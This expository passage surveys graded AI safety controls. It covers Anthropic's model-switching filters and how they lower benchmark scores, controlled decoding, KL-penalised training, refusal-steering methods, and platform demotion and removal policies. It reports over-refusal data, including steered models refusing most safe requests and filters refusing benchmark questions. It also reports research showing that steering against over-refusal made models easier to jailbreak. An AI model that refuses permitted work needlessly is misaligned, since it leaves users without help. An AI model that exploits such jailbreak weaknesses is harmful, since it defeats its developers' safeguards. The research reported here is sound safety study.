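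The fallback depends on what each model can do. Biology requests go from Fable to Opus 5, and requests for offensive cybersecurity techniques go to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 has no fallback for biology because it is less capable of the long research tasks that could lead to serious harm. The more capable Opus 5.5 does have one. The same question can be acceptable for one model but not another because its risk depends on how good the answer would be. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 both block attempts to extract a model's internal reasoning, with no fallback.

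The filters check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger one. If the request stays in the conversation, switching back to Fable may trigger the filter again.

### What the filters do to benchmark scores

Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, an independent testing company, got refusals on nearly 100% of questions in the flagged subjects of biology and cybersecurity.

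Vals AI scored the model in two ways, once with Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions and once with every refusal as a failure:

| Test | With fallback | Refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

The overall score barely changed, but on the science questions Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th. The 37.6-point gap consists of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly, so Fable 5 must have refused at least that share of the test. The API refuses these questions by default, so developers who don't set up a fallback get the lower score. These results predate the August change to the biology filter.

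Switching to a fallback model doesn't always make up for the loss of the original. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long practical tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone and 17.6% of those the filter diverted to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier, so the difference doesn't isolate the filter's effect.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 allow a cleaner comparison because they have the same weights but different safeguards. According to paddo, Anthropic's own results show that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. Anthropic attributed the gap to cybersecurity filters that triggered on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

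Anthropic kept the same division in version 5.2, released in November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model with two forms of access. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. Verification gives the company information that a filter can't get from the text of a request. A vaccine researcher and someone who wants to build a weapon may type the same question, and no threshold on a text-only score can separate them.

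## Graded control in language models: reweighted decoding and steering

A refusal filter estimates how likely an answer is to be harmful and reduces that estimate to a yes or no. Developers can also use the estimate to make each token or answer more or less likely, while the model writes or through training. A third method, activation steering, changes the model's activations and can work without any estimate of risk.

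### Decoding by expected outcome

Controlled decoding is the closest match to soft downweighting. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, leave the language model unchanged and add a second network, the prefix scorer, which predicts how good the finished answer will be. Let $h$ be the text so far and $V(h, a)$ the average final reward if the base model continues after token $a$. The new probability of $a$ is

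$$\pi_\lambda(a \mid h) \propto \pi(a \mid h)\, e^{\lambda V(h, a)}$$

This is exponential weighting with expected reward in place of negative risk. At each token, it gives the best trade-off between expected reward and KL divergence from the base model.

In the earlier two-token example, the answer is safe with probability 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B. If a safe answer earns a reward of 1 and an unsafe one 0, these probabilities are also the values of $V$. With $\lambda = 2$, the share of answers that start with A falls from 50% to 17%, and the share of unsafe answers falls from 50% to about 10%.

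Reweighting whole answers by $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is the final reward, gives slightly different results. With $\lambda = 2$, 20% of answers would start with A and 12% would be unsafe. To match this one token at a time, the scorer would have to average $e^{\lambda r}$ over all continuations, but controlled decoding takes the exponential of the average reward. The difference matters more as $\lambda$ grows. The share of answers starting with A then approaches 10% under whole-answer reweighting, the same as under a veto on whole answers, but approaches zero under the token-level version.

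The prefix scorer can learn in two ways. FUDGE, an earlier method by Yang and Klein, has the base model write complete answers, scores them, and trains the scorer to predict the final score from every partial answer. CD-Q, which Mudgal and colleagues propose, trains the scorer so that its prediction for a partial answer equals its average prediction one token later. This lets it learn from answers the base model didn't write.

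Developers can also apply the scorer to blocks of text. The model writes several continuations of a fixed length, the system keeps the one with the highest score, and the process repeats. Mudgal and colleagues report that this method needs up to ten times fewer candidates to reach the same reward as choosing among complete answers. The system can also show users each block as soon as it is chosen.

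### Training with a KL penalty

A developer can build the reweighting into the model itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns to predict which of two answers people prefer, and the language model then trains to score well on it. Most developers add a penalty for departing from the original model $\pi_0$, so training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

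where $y$ is a whole answer and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that the best policy for this objective is the original model with exponential weights:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The proof is essentially the one given earlier for exponential weights. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), a paper on agents whose model parameters are inaccessible, restates it for an agent's whole course of action.

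A smaller $\beta$ brings the result closer to a veto. If a harmful answer scores one point less than a harmless one, $\beta = 0.5$ makes it about seven times less likely relative to the harmless one, and $\beta = 0.1$ makes it about 22,000 times less likely. With no penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

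Other constraints from earlier sections fit this formula. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that an answer is safe and $\beta = 1$, the weight is that probability, as in the probabilistic shield of Yang and colleagues. Korbak and colleagues describe a chatbot that must never swear, so the weight is zero for any text with a swear word and one for all other text. No finite reward can reproduce this hard veto on whole answers.

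Korbak and colleagues recommend separating the choice of target distribution from the method of reaching it, such as training, decoding with a scorer, or discarding bad answers. This separation helps to locate failures. If a model often gives a harmful answer, the target may be wrong because the reward model rates that answer too highly, or training may not have reached the target. A wrong target is hard to avoid, since a reward model only approximates what people want and a language model can learn to produce answers that it overrates.

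### Setting the penalty from a harm budget

When one reward covers both helpfulness and safety, someone has to decide how much a unit of harm should count. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, derive this number from a limit on average harm. They use separate models for reward $r$ and cost $c$, and weight each answer by

$$e^{(r - \lambda c)/\beta}$$

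To find $\lambda$, they draw several answers from the base model for each of a small set of prompts and score each answer. They can then use the weights to estimate the average cost for any trial value of $\lambda$. As with the exponential weights for single actions, raising $\lambda$ never increases this cost, so a simple search finds the smallest value that meets the limit. The limit applies to the average over all prompts, so a model can meet it while giving very harmful answers to a few prompts if it gives harmless answers to many others.

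The researchers tested the method on two language models with about three billion parameters each. The simplest version, best-of-N, draws several complete answers and returns the one with the highest $r - \lambda c$. For the Llama model, the search selected $\lambda = 0.6$. Smaller values violated the cost limit, and larger ones reduced helpfulness more than necessary.

They also compared best-of-N with three methods that reweight tokens. On 1,024 test prompts, specialised scoring models rated the token methods safer but less helpful than the model without any safety treatment. Best-of-N had the best balance of safety and helpfulness among methods that don't change the model's weights, but a model fine-tuned under a cost constraint did better.

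The token methods' problems come partly from how they score unfinished answers. One uses a reward model trained only on finished answers. Another treats every fragment of a preferred answer as preferable too. CD-Q, which predicts the final outcome, performed best of the three.

When GPT-4o-mini judged the answers instead, changing $\lambda$ made little difference to best-of-N. Chittepu and colleagues argue that this judge mixes up helpfulness and harmlessness, because its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised models. They may be right, but the size of the safety gain still depends on which judge one trusts.

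### How activation steering changes probabilities

Activation steering changes a model's activations directly, so it doesn't need a scorer for every token. The developer records the activations on some requests that the model refuses and some that it answers, then averages each group. The difference between the two averages is a refusal direction $d$. As the model writes, the system replaces its activations $h$ with $h + \alpha d$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering.

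Near the output, the effect is easy to calculate. The model computes each token's logit roughly as the product of its final activations with a fixed vector $u_i$ for that token. Adding $\alpha d$ raises the logit by $\alpha\, u_i \cdot d$, which multiplies the token's probability by

$$e^{\alpha\, u_i \cdot d}$$

before rescaling. Suppose a token that begins a refusal has a probability of 0.05. If its logit rises by 2 and the others stay the same, its probability becomes 0.28. If it rises by 4, the probability becomes 0.74. The first token matters a great deal, because an answer that begins with an apology usually continues as a refusal.

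Whether the result is graded depends on how the system picks tokens. Suppose the most likely first token of a normal answer had a probability of 0.6. The smaller push lowers this to 0.45, which still exceeds 0.28, while the larger one lowers it to 0.16. A system that samples would refuse more often under either push. A system that always takes the most likely token would never refuse under the smaller push and would always refuse under the larger one.

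Steering has the same mathematical form as exponential weighting, but plain steering doesn't use a risk estimate, so it applies the same push to a request for a cake recipe as to a request for bomb instructions. In the simplified case above, a push of 4 multiplies the odds of refusing by about 55. If the model would have refused a harmless request 1% of the time, it now refuses it 36% of the time.

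A uniform push also leaves requests in the same order, from least to most likely to be refused, so its effect is similar to lowering the threshold of a refusal filter. The model refuses more harmful requests, but also more of the harmless ones that it already had some chance of refusing.

Most systems apply steering at a middle layer, where this calculation is only a rough guide. Later layers transform the change in complicated ways, and strong steering can produce activations unlike any that occur normally.

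### What steering does to safe tasks

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, measured these drawbacks on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model that had already had extensive safety training. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features out of many, in this case 32 out of 24,576. They asked Phi-3 Mini for instructions to make a Molotov cocktail and found fewer than 100 features that were active at more than one token of its refusal. They then raised candidate features one at a time on 250 other prompts and found the one that increased refusals most consistently.

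Steering held this feature at a fixed high value, 10 or 12, for every prompt. The table compares steering with a system prompt asking the model to consider safety before answering.

| | No steering | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
| Safe requests refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% | 29.4% |
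| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

Steering made the model much more likely to refuse unsafe requests, but at the higher setting the model also refused most of the safe ones. The system prompt had little effect on the two ability tests and stopped slightly more of the multi-turn attacks, in which a user works towards a harmful request over a long conversation. But on a second set of safe requests, many of which contain alarming words such as "kill", the model refused 55.2% of the time with the system prompt and 45.6% with the stronger steering.

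The lower test scores are more surprising than the extra refusals. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the steered model's answers to the knowledge and mathematics questions. It got more of them wrong, and it picked option C far too often on the multiple-choice questions. Raising an unrelated feature that made the model talk about philosophy could reduce scores even more. The damage therefore seems to come from this way of steering rather than from a conflict between safety and ability. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern, with refusals of unsafe requests rising from 59.8% to 80.0% and its mathematics score falling from 78.9% to 60.7%.

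Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed 11 directions from different reasons for not complying, such as crime, hate speech, missing information and requests that treat the model as human. The directions were clearly distinct, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

The researchers then steered three models along each direction and tested them on 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. They chose the prompts so that each unsteered model refused exactly half of each group. Along nearly every direction, refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together. For example, steering Gemma 2 along any of the directions made it refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in how the model refused. Some produced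 moral objections, while others produced brief expressions of confusion or reminders that the model isn't human.

At such high rates any two directions will look alike, so these figures alone don't show that the trade-off is the same at every steering strength. But Joad and colleagues also tested weaker steering and report the same pattern. They built other directions from small groups of sparse-autoencoder features. In Gemma 2, the best of these raised accuracy only from 50% without steering to 56%, counting refused harmful prompts and answered harmless ones as correct.

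### Side effects that standard tests miss

Steering can also make a model refuse less, for instance when it turns down too many harmless requests. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested five such methods on four models. They distinguish three requirements:

- General abilities, such as fluency and mathematics, should stay the same.
- The model should still refuse plainly harmful requests.
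- It should still refuse them when a user adds a jailbreak, a piece of text designed to get around its safeguards.

Most earlier evaluations covered only the first requirement, and almost none covered the third.

On Llama 3.1 8B, all five methods made the model answer more of the harmless requests in the main test set, and its general abilities changed little. The safety score on plainly harmful requests fell from 0.97 by at most 0.10. With jailbreaks added, the score started at 0.55 and fell by between 0.19 and 0.30. The other three models also became easier to jailbreak, although their scores fell less. This happened even though the training examples included refusals of harmful requests.

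Goyal and Daumé suggest that a jailbreak moves the activations of a harmful request towards those of harmless ones, so steering the model towards answering harmless requests also affects the disguised harmful ones. The same pattern could arise without any special overlap if steering had an equal effect on every request. If it reduced the log-odds of refusing by 1 throughout, a refusal rate of 97% would fall to 92%, but one of 55% would fall to 31%. The drop is largest for the requests that the model was already handling least reliably, so a test on obviously harmful requests would barely detect it.

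### Steering only above a threshold

Conditional steering, or CAST, tries to avoid pushing the model to refuse harmless requests. It compares a request's activations with a pattern typical of harmful requests and adds the refusal direction only if the match passes a threshold. This combines elements of both constraints, because the decision to intervene is yes-or-no, as in a refusal filter, but the intervention only makes a refusal more likely. In this respect, CAST resembles the veto with random exceptions.

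The result then depends on the threshold test. In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) set up CAST with its standard search procedure and tested it on questions unlike those used to build it. The threshold test misclassified many ordinary mathematics problems as harmful requests. Llama 3.1's score on school mathematics fell from 74.6% to 0.4%, and Qwen2.5's from 82.9% to 1.1%.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest using a separate classifier and steering the model only on borderline prompts, where the classifier is uncertain. A developer could then refuse outright only those requests with a very high estimated risk.

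### Letting the strength follow the estimate

Later methods vary the strength of the push. AdaSteer adjusts it according to where a request's activations lie along a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. AlphaSteer learns a transformation that should produce almost no push on harmless requests and a strong one on harmful ones. Such grading would help a great deal if the estimate of risk were reliable. Suppose the model would refuse each of two requests 1% of the time without steering, and the push adds five times the estimated risk to the log-odds of refusal. The model would still refuse a request with a risk of 0.01 about 1% of the time, but it would refuse one with a risk of 0.9 about 48% of the time.

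In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) compared these methods with plain and conditional steering on requests that are hard to tell apart. They began with 15,314 prompts and eight open models, and selected 50 requests per model that had produced clearly harmful answers. For each request, another language model wrote 19 harmful variants, including paraphrases, translations and misspellings. It also wrote ten harmless neighbours, five with the same sentence structure and five with the same alarming words.

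The table shows results for two of the four models in the main test. Harmful requests include the original and its variants. The last column for each model gives the change in its MMLU score in percentage points.

| Method | Llama 8B: harmful refused | Llama 8B: harmless refused | Llama 8B: MMLU | Gemma 4B: harmful refused | Gemma 4B: harmless refused | Gemma 4B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
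| No steering | 31.2% | 2.9% | – | 18.2% | 1.2% | – |
| Plain steering | 88.4% | 52.2% | −6.2 | 87.1% | 71.6% | −17.2 |
| Conditional (CAST) | 81.5% | 29.2% | −0.1 | 58.5% | 23.2% | −0.5 |
| AdaSteer | 88.5% | 34.7% | −5.8 | 87.6% | 13.3% | −4.0 |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 26.2% | −2.5 | 65.8% | 5.2% | −10.2 |

Plain steering was the least selective by a wide margin. On Gemma, both graded methods refused more harmful requests than CAST and fewer harmless ones. On Llama, the differences were smaller, and AdaSteer refused more of both kinds. The methods also estimate harmfulness in different ways, so the results don't isolate the effect of grading.

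CAST had almost no effect on MMLU scores, probably because ordinary quiz questions stayed below its threshold and so received no push. A graded method may still apply a small push on such questions. But the MMLU scores did not show that CAST was also refusing more than a fifth of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Canesse and colleagues conclude that a general ability test can't replace a test on requests close to the ones a developer wants to block.

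The types of error also differed. AlphaSteer on Llama mostly refused harmless requests that shared a harmful request's structure, and seldom refused those that shared only its words. CAST on Gemma had more trouble with harmless requests that shared the words.

### When the estimate measures the wrong thing

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, began with a rule in which the model's own activations set the strength:

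$$h' = h + \alpha\,(h \cdot d)\,d$$

Here $d$ has length one, so $h \cdot d$ measures how far the activations already point towards refusal. Setting $\alpha = 1$ doubles this signal, so 2 becomes 4 and 0.1 becomes 0.2. A negative signal also doubles, which moves the activations further towards answering. The researchers computed the direction from text alone and tested it on models that also accept images.

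This worked to some extent at many layers, but it also made the models refuse harmless images. Steering at one layer of Gemma 3 made the model refuse 96.4% of them. The activations for almost any image pointed towards refusal, so the signal partly measured whether the input was an image. To correct this, D'Incà and colleagues average the activations for randomly coloured pictures and subtract that average before measuring the signal.

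The final method, MARS, is less graded than the first rule. It steers only if the corrected signal is positive, and the length of the step depends on the distance to the nearer of two average activations, one for refused text requests and one for answered ones. A barely positive signal can therefore trigger as large a step as a strong one. The limit on distance is meant to keep the activations within a familiar range.

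On 5,000 pairs of safe and unsafe images, MARS raised Qwen3-VL's refusal rate from 14.2% to 78.5% on unsafe images and from 0.1% to 2.2% on safe ones. InternVL 3.5's refusal rate rose from 11.2% to 70.4% on unsafe images and from 0.5% to 10.3% on safe ones. Ability scores stayed almost the same for four of the five models, but Qwen3.5's score on a test of university-level questions fell from 50.8% to 38.2%.

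The correction for images mattered more than the cutoff at zero. Without the correction, the model Molmo2 refused 99.2% of safe images, compared with 7.3% under the full method. When D'Incà and colleagues removed the cutoff in three models, refusal rates hardly changed and ability scores fell by at most two points.

### Partial answers in place of refusals

The methods so far mostly change how often a model refuses. Another approach gives it something useful to write when it can't answer in full. Take a request with three possible replies:

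| Reply | Risk | Base model | Exponential weights, λ = 5 | Veto on replies above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full details | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0 |
| General explanation | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

Both constraints make the general explanation the most likely reply because each is applied to every reply separately. A filter that blocks the request would leave only the refusal. So for partial answers, whether a constraint applies to requests or replies matters more than whether it is a veto or a graded weight.

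OpenAI adopted this approach in 2025 with what it calls safe completions. This training scores the safety of the model's output and doesn't treat refusal as the only safe response to a harmful request. The model learns to stay within the rules while giving a short explanation or suggesting an acceptable alternative.

ALTSTEER aims for a similar result without retraining. It measures how well a request's activations align with the refusal direction, averages this over all layers, and steers only if the average is positive. It then steers along both the refusal direction and a second direction, which runs from refusals that give neither a reason nor a safe alternative to refusals that give both. Any part of the second direction that lies along the refusal direction is removed.

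The strengths change as the answer grows. At token $i$ of a maximum of $T$, they are

$$\lambda_{\text{ref}}\Big(1 - \sqrt{i/T}\Big) \quad \text{and} \quad \lambda_{\text{alt}}\Big(1 + \sqrt{i/T}\Big)$$

For Llama 3.1, $T$ is 512, and the initial strengths are 1.5 for refusal and 1.0 for alternatives. By token 128, the refusal strength has fallen to 0.75 and the alternatives strength has risen to 1.5, so the model tends to begin with a refusal and continue with an explanation or a safer suggestion.

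The next table gives results for Llama 3.1 on four sets of harmful requests. An alternative counts as unsafe if the reply containing it also provides harmful content.

| | Replies with an alternative | Share of these that were unsafe | Replies with a safe alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 8.6% | 22.4% |
| Refusal direction only | 24.4% | 5.5% | 23.0% |
| Alternative direction only | 66.6% | 24.9% | 50.0% |
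| Both (ALTSTEER) | 74.6% | 18.0% | 61.1% |

ALTSTEER nearly tripled the share of replies with a safe alternative, but replies with an unsafe alternative also rose, from about 2% of all replies to about 13%. The table leaves out harmful replies that offer no alternative, so it doesn't show the change in total harm. Steering with the alternative direction alone was more often unsafe, so starting with a refusal helped, but it didn't prevent the model from giving harmful details later in the reply.

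Steering barely reduced performance on ordinary tasks. Llama's score on school mathematics fell from 74.6% to 74.3%, largely because the gate rarely opened on harmless requests. About 96% of the requests that triggered it were harmful. Being this selective also made the gate miss nearly a quarter of the harmful requests, which then got no protection from steering.

ALTSTEER made little difference to Qwen2.5, which offered a safe alternative in 84.3% of its replies to harmful requests without it and 83.1% with it. Kwon, Lim and colleagues also note that checking a finished answer and rewriting it may give better replies if a developer can accept the extra computation.

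## Removing content, reducing its reach, and telling the people affected

Online platforms constrain the systems that choose which posts each person sees. If a post may be harmful, the platform can remove it or show it to fewer people. Removal is a hard veto, and reduced distribution usually resembles soft downweighting. Removal is also easier to notice, because an author can see that a post has disappeared but may never learn that it reached a smaller audience.

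### How platforms reduce a post's reach

Gillespie (2022), in *Do Not Recommend?*, argues that reduction is a form of content moderation and deserves the same scrutiny as removal. A reduced post stays on the site for anyone who looks for it, but the platform recommends it less often or not at all. Facebook announced its reduction policy in May 2018 and YouTube in January 2019, and most large platforms have since done something similar. YouTube reduces "borderline content", which comes close to breaking its rules, and harmful misinformation such as fake cures.

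Platforms use classifier scores to decide both what to remove and what to demote. Facebook seems to use the same classifiers for both, removing the posts with the highest scores and demoting some that score slightly lower. The weight function then drops in steps. For example, a post might keep its full weight up to a score of 0.7, drop to a weight of 0.3 between 0.7 and 0.9, and have zero weight above that. YouTube instead trained a separate classifier for borderline videos, using ratings from thousands of freelancers, who had time to look up a video's claims before rating it.

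YouTube's recommendation system first picks a few hundred candidate videos for a user and then ranks them. Dropping a video from the candidates is a hard veto on recommending it, though it stays on the site. Lowering the video's rank makes the system recommend it less often. Platforms can also limit either measure to some users, such as those in a certain region or below a certain age.

Lowering a rank has a less predictable effect than multiplying a probability. Suppose a feed shows each user the ten videos with the highest scores, and a borderline video loses 2 points. It drops out of the feed if it was 1 point ahead of the eleventh video, but stays if it was 3 points ahead. Gillespie notes that a borderline video can still rank highly if it closely fits a user's search and viewing history.

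Reach is also cumulative, because who sees a post tomorrow depends partly on who sees it today. Suppose 1,000 followers see a post and each view leads to 0.9 further views on average. The post will get 1,000 / (1 − 0.9) = 10,000 views in total. If the platform halves that average to 0.45, the total falls by 82%, to about 1,800.

For the same reason, nobody can tell how far a particular post would have spread without the reduction. YouTube reported in 2019 that Americans spent 70% less time on average watching borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. Outsiders can hardly check this, because YouTube decides which videos count as borderline.

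### Why platforms reduce instead of removing

A platform could change its rules to remove posts it considers harmful. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in 2018 that this would only move the problem, because posts attract more engagement the closer they come to breaking the rules, whatever the rules are. Gillespie doubts this theory and points out that Zuckerberg's graphs only look mathematical.

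Platform employees gave Gillespie the more practical reason that demoting a post carries less political risk than deleting it. Gillespie suspects money also matters, since a platform can still earn advertising revenue from people who seek out the demoted post. Reduction also lets a platform act quickly against content that its staff consider harmful but can't yet define precisely. This resembles the case for soft downweighting when risk estimates are uncertain.

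A vague category makes a decision harder to contest. Gillespie argues that reducing content's reach has all the problems of removing it, including possible bias and unequal effects on different groups, and also hides the decisions. Gillespie still allows that it may be the most mature step platforms have taken, because recommendation systems can't avoid favouring some content.

Reddit is more open about its version, the quarantine. People who haven't subscribed to a quarantined forum don't see its posts on the front page, in search results or in recommendations, while subscribers keep their access. A ban removes the forum for everyone, whereas a quarantine is close to a veto for nonsubscribers and leaves subscribers' exposure largely unchanged.

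### Deleting and hiding comments on Facebook

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) measured how both tools affect what people write afterwards. The study covered 412 million public comments that US adults posted on Facebook in English between June and August 2022. Cheng worked at Meta, which owns Facebook.

A classifier scored each comment for how likely it was to break Facebook's rules on violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold, so other people saw them only if they changed their settings to show all comments. It deleted comments that scored above a higher threshold and sent their authors a warning. It also blocked repeat offenders from posting for 24 hours.

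Comments just above a threshold should be much like those just below it, apart from what Facebook does to them. The researchers therefore compared the two groups, giving more weight to comments closer to the threshold. Facebook also deletes some low-scoring comments after user reports and spares some high-scoring ones, so they divided the change in later behaviour at the threshold by the change in the share of comments deleted. For example, if that share rises from 20% to 70% and later violations fall by 0.06 per person, the estimated effect of a deletion is 0.06 / 0.5 = 0.12 fewer violations.

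The table shows the main results. An intervention means that Facebook hid or deleted a later comment. The thread figures cover threads with 20 or fewer comments at the time, and the author figures cover people without a recent violation.

| Outcome | Average just below the deletion threshold | Effect of deleting | Effect of hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later interventions in the thread | 1.5 | −0.95 | +0.02 |
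| Later comments in the thread | 27.7 | −13.2 | +0.7 |
| Interventions against the author, 7 days | 0.23 | −0.12 | +0.01 |
| Comments by the author, 7 days | 13 | −4.6 | −0.6 |
| Interventions against the author, 28 days | – | −0.19 | +0.03 |
| Comments by the author, 28 days | – | −2.0 | −0.4 |

Deletion roughly halved interventions against the author in the following week. After four weeks, this effect was still significant but the drop in commenting was not, so authors seem to have returned to the conversation and broken fewer rules. None of the effects of hiding were statistically significant, even though its author sample was more than four times as large as the one for deletion. The 95% confidence interval for hiding in the first week rules out a fall of more than 0.011 interventions, which is less than a tenth of the effect of deletion.

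Hiding may still be useful, because its main purpose is to keep people from seeing a comment, and the study didn't measure that. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also point out that hiding might have a larger effect at a higher threshold.

The warning may explain part of the difference between deleting and hiding comments. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues describe a warning only for deletion, so people whose comments were hidden may not have known that anything had happened. Other people in short threads also had about 0.88 fewer interventions after a deletion, although they received no warning and saw no sign of the deleted comment. The researchers take this as support for the idea that rule-breaking is contagious. But Facebook was generally already hiding comments just below the deletion threshold, so few people would have seen a comment near the threshold whether it was hidden or deleted. The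 warned commenter may instead have left the argument, giving others less to respond to.

The study also counts interventions rather than violations, so its figures would look the same whether some people stopped making threats or learned to phrase them in ways the classifier missed.

### Meta's higher thresholds in 2025

In January 2025, Meta announced changes to allow more speech on Facebook and Instagram and make fewer mistakes. It kept searching for illegal and severe violations itself but relied more on user reports for lesser ones. It also raised the thresholds for automated removal and sometimes required several reviews. Before the change, 10% to 20% of Meta's millions of daily removals were mistakes, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025).

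Meta halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) later put the reduction at more than 75%. But total removals fell by as much as 50%, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. If a platform removes half as many posts with the same accuracy, it also makes half as many mistakes.

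Precision, the share of removals that are correct, separates the effect of removing fewer posts from the effect of removing them more accurately. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave worldwide precision for the first time, at more than 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram. By the middle of 2026 it was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), so about one removal in twelve was still a mistake. The earlier rate was 10% to 20%. That improvement is smaller than the 75% cut in American mistakes, so removing fewer posts probably explains much of the cut. The comparison is rough because the figures may cover different countries.

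Meta reports prevalence, an estimate of the share of content views that go to rule-breaking content, to judge what the higher thresholds let through. Prevalence stayed about the same for most types of content in early 2025, but on Facebook, bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. Violent and graphic content rose more, as shown in the next table, which combines the reports above with Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

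| Quarter | Violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| Early 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Mainly new training and procedures for reviewers |
| Late 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

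Prevalence roughly tripled, but Meta changed how it measures prevalence during that period, so the table can't isolate the effect of the thresholds. As SMEX points out, Meta also now measures prevalence against the looser rules it adopted in January 2025, so a post that those rules allow no longer counts, however many people see it.

Better detection can reduce harmful content without a stricter threshold. Meta used large language models to find nudity and sexual content that its systems had missed, and prevalence on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026.

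The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, did its own analysis of nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the US Congress in the six months before and after the change (The Star's *Watchdog*, 2026). Abusive comments rose from 24,000 to 78,000, according to ASIS International (2026). Among these, violent threats rose from 1,800 to 7,600 and hateful comments from 6,900 to 30,000, according to Social Media Today.

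These increases are much larger than those in Meta's figures for early 2025, but a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of them Meta caused. A new president took office in the same month, and political anger may have grown for other reasons. Comments that Facebook had deleted were presumably missing from the data, so part of the rise may reflect Facebook deleting less abuse rather than people writing more. The group used an AI classifier to identify abuse, and Meta disputes the group's conclusions, according to Particle News' *Meta Moderation Rollback Linked to Surge in Threats Against US Lawmakers*.

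Meta also cut back its demotions in 2025. Iyer (2025), in *To Evaluate Meta's Shift, Focus on the Product Changes, Not the Moderation*, expected the ranking changes to matter more than the removal changes, and found them the least clear. Meta's summaries of its reports contain no figures on demotions. Prevalence partly reflects demotions because it counts views, but it covers only posts that break the rules, so it doesn't show whether people now see more borderline content, the main target of demotion.

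### The right to know about a demotion

Gillespie complained in 2022 that platforms published no data on reduction and that users had to guess whether it had happened to them. The European Union's Digital Services Act has since changed this, at least in law. Article 17, as quoted in Techdirt's *DSA Ruling* (2024), requires platforms to give users a statement of reasons for "any restrictions of the visibility" of their posts, including demotion and removal. The statement must cover the facts and the rule behind the decision, whether the platform used automated tools, and how the user can challenge it.

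Danny Mekić, a legal academic and privacy activist in Amsterdam, sued X, formerly Twitter, after it restricted the visibility of his account. X claimed that it had notified him several times, but in July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled for Mekić and awarded him damages. In *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, Leerssen (2024) believes this was the first ruling on undisclosed demotion, or shadow banning, under Article 17 of the DSA. According to Pinsent Masons, the court also found that X had violated EU data protection law.

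Techdirt objects that the rule forces platforms to explain themselves to trolls. A secret restriction can work against malicious users because they don't know about it and so don't open a new account. The law exempts deceptive commercial content in large volumes, which covers much spam, but has no general exception for people who behave badly.

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) counts 165 million decisions that users challenged through platforms' own complaint systems. Platforms reversed 30% of them, almost 50 million. People are more likely to appeal when they think the platform is wrong, so the 30% can't be taken as the error rate for all decisions. The total also combines removals, suspensions and demotions, so it doesn't show how often platforms reverse demotions.

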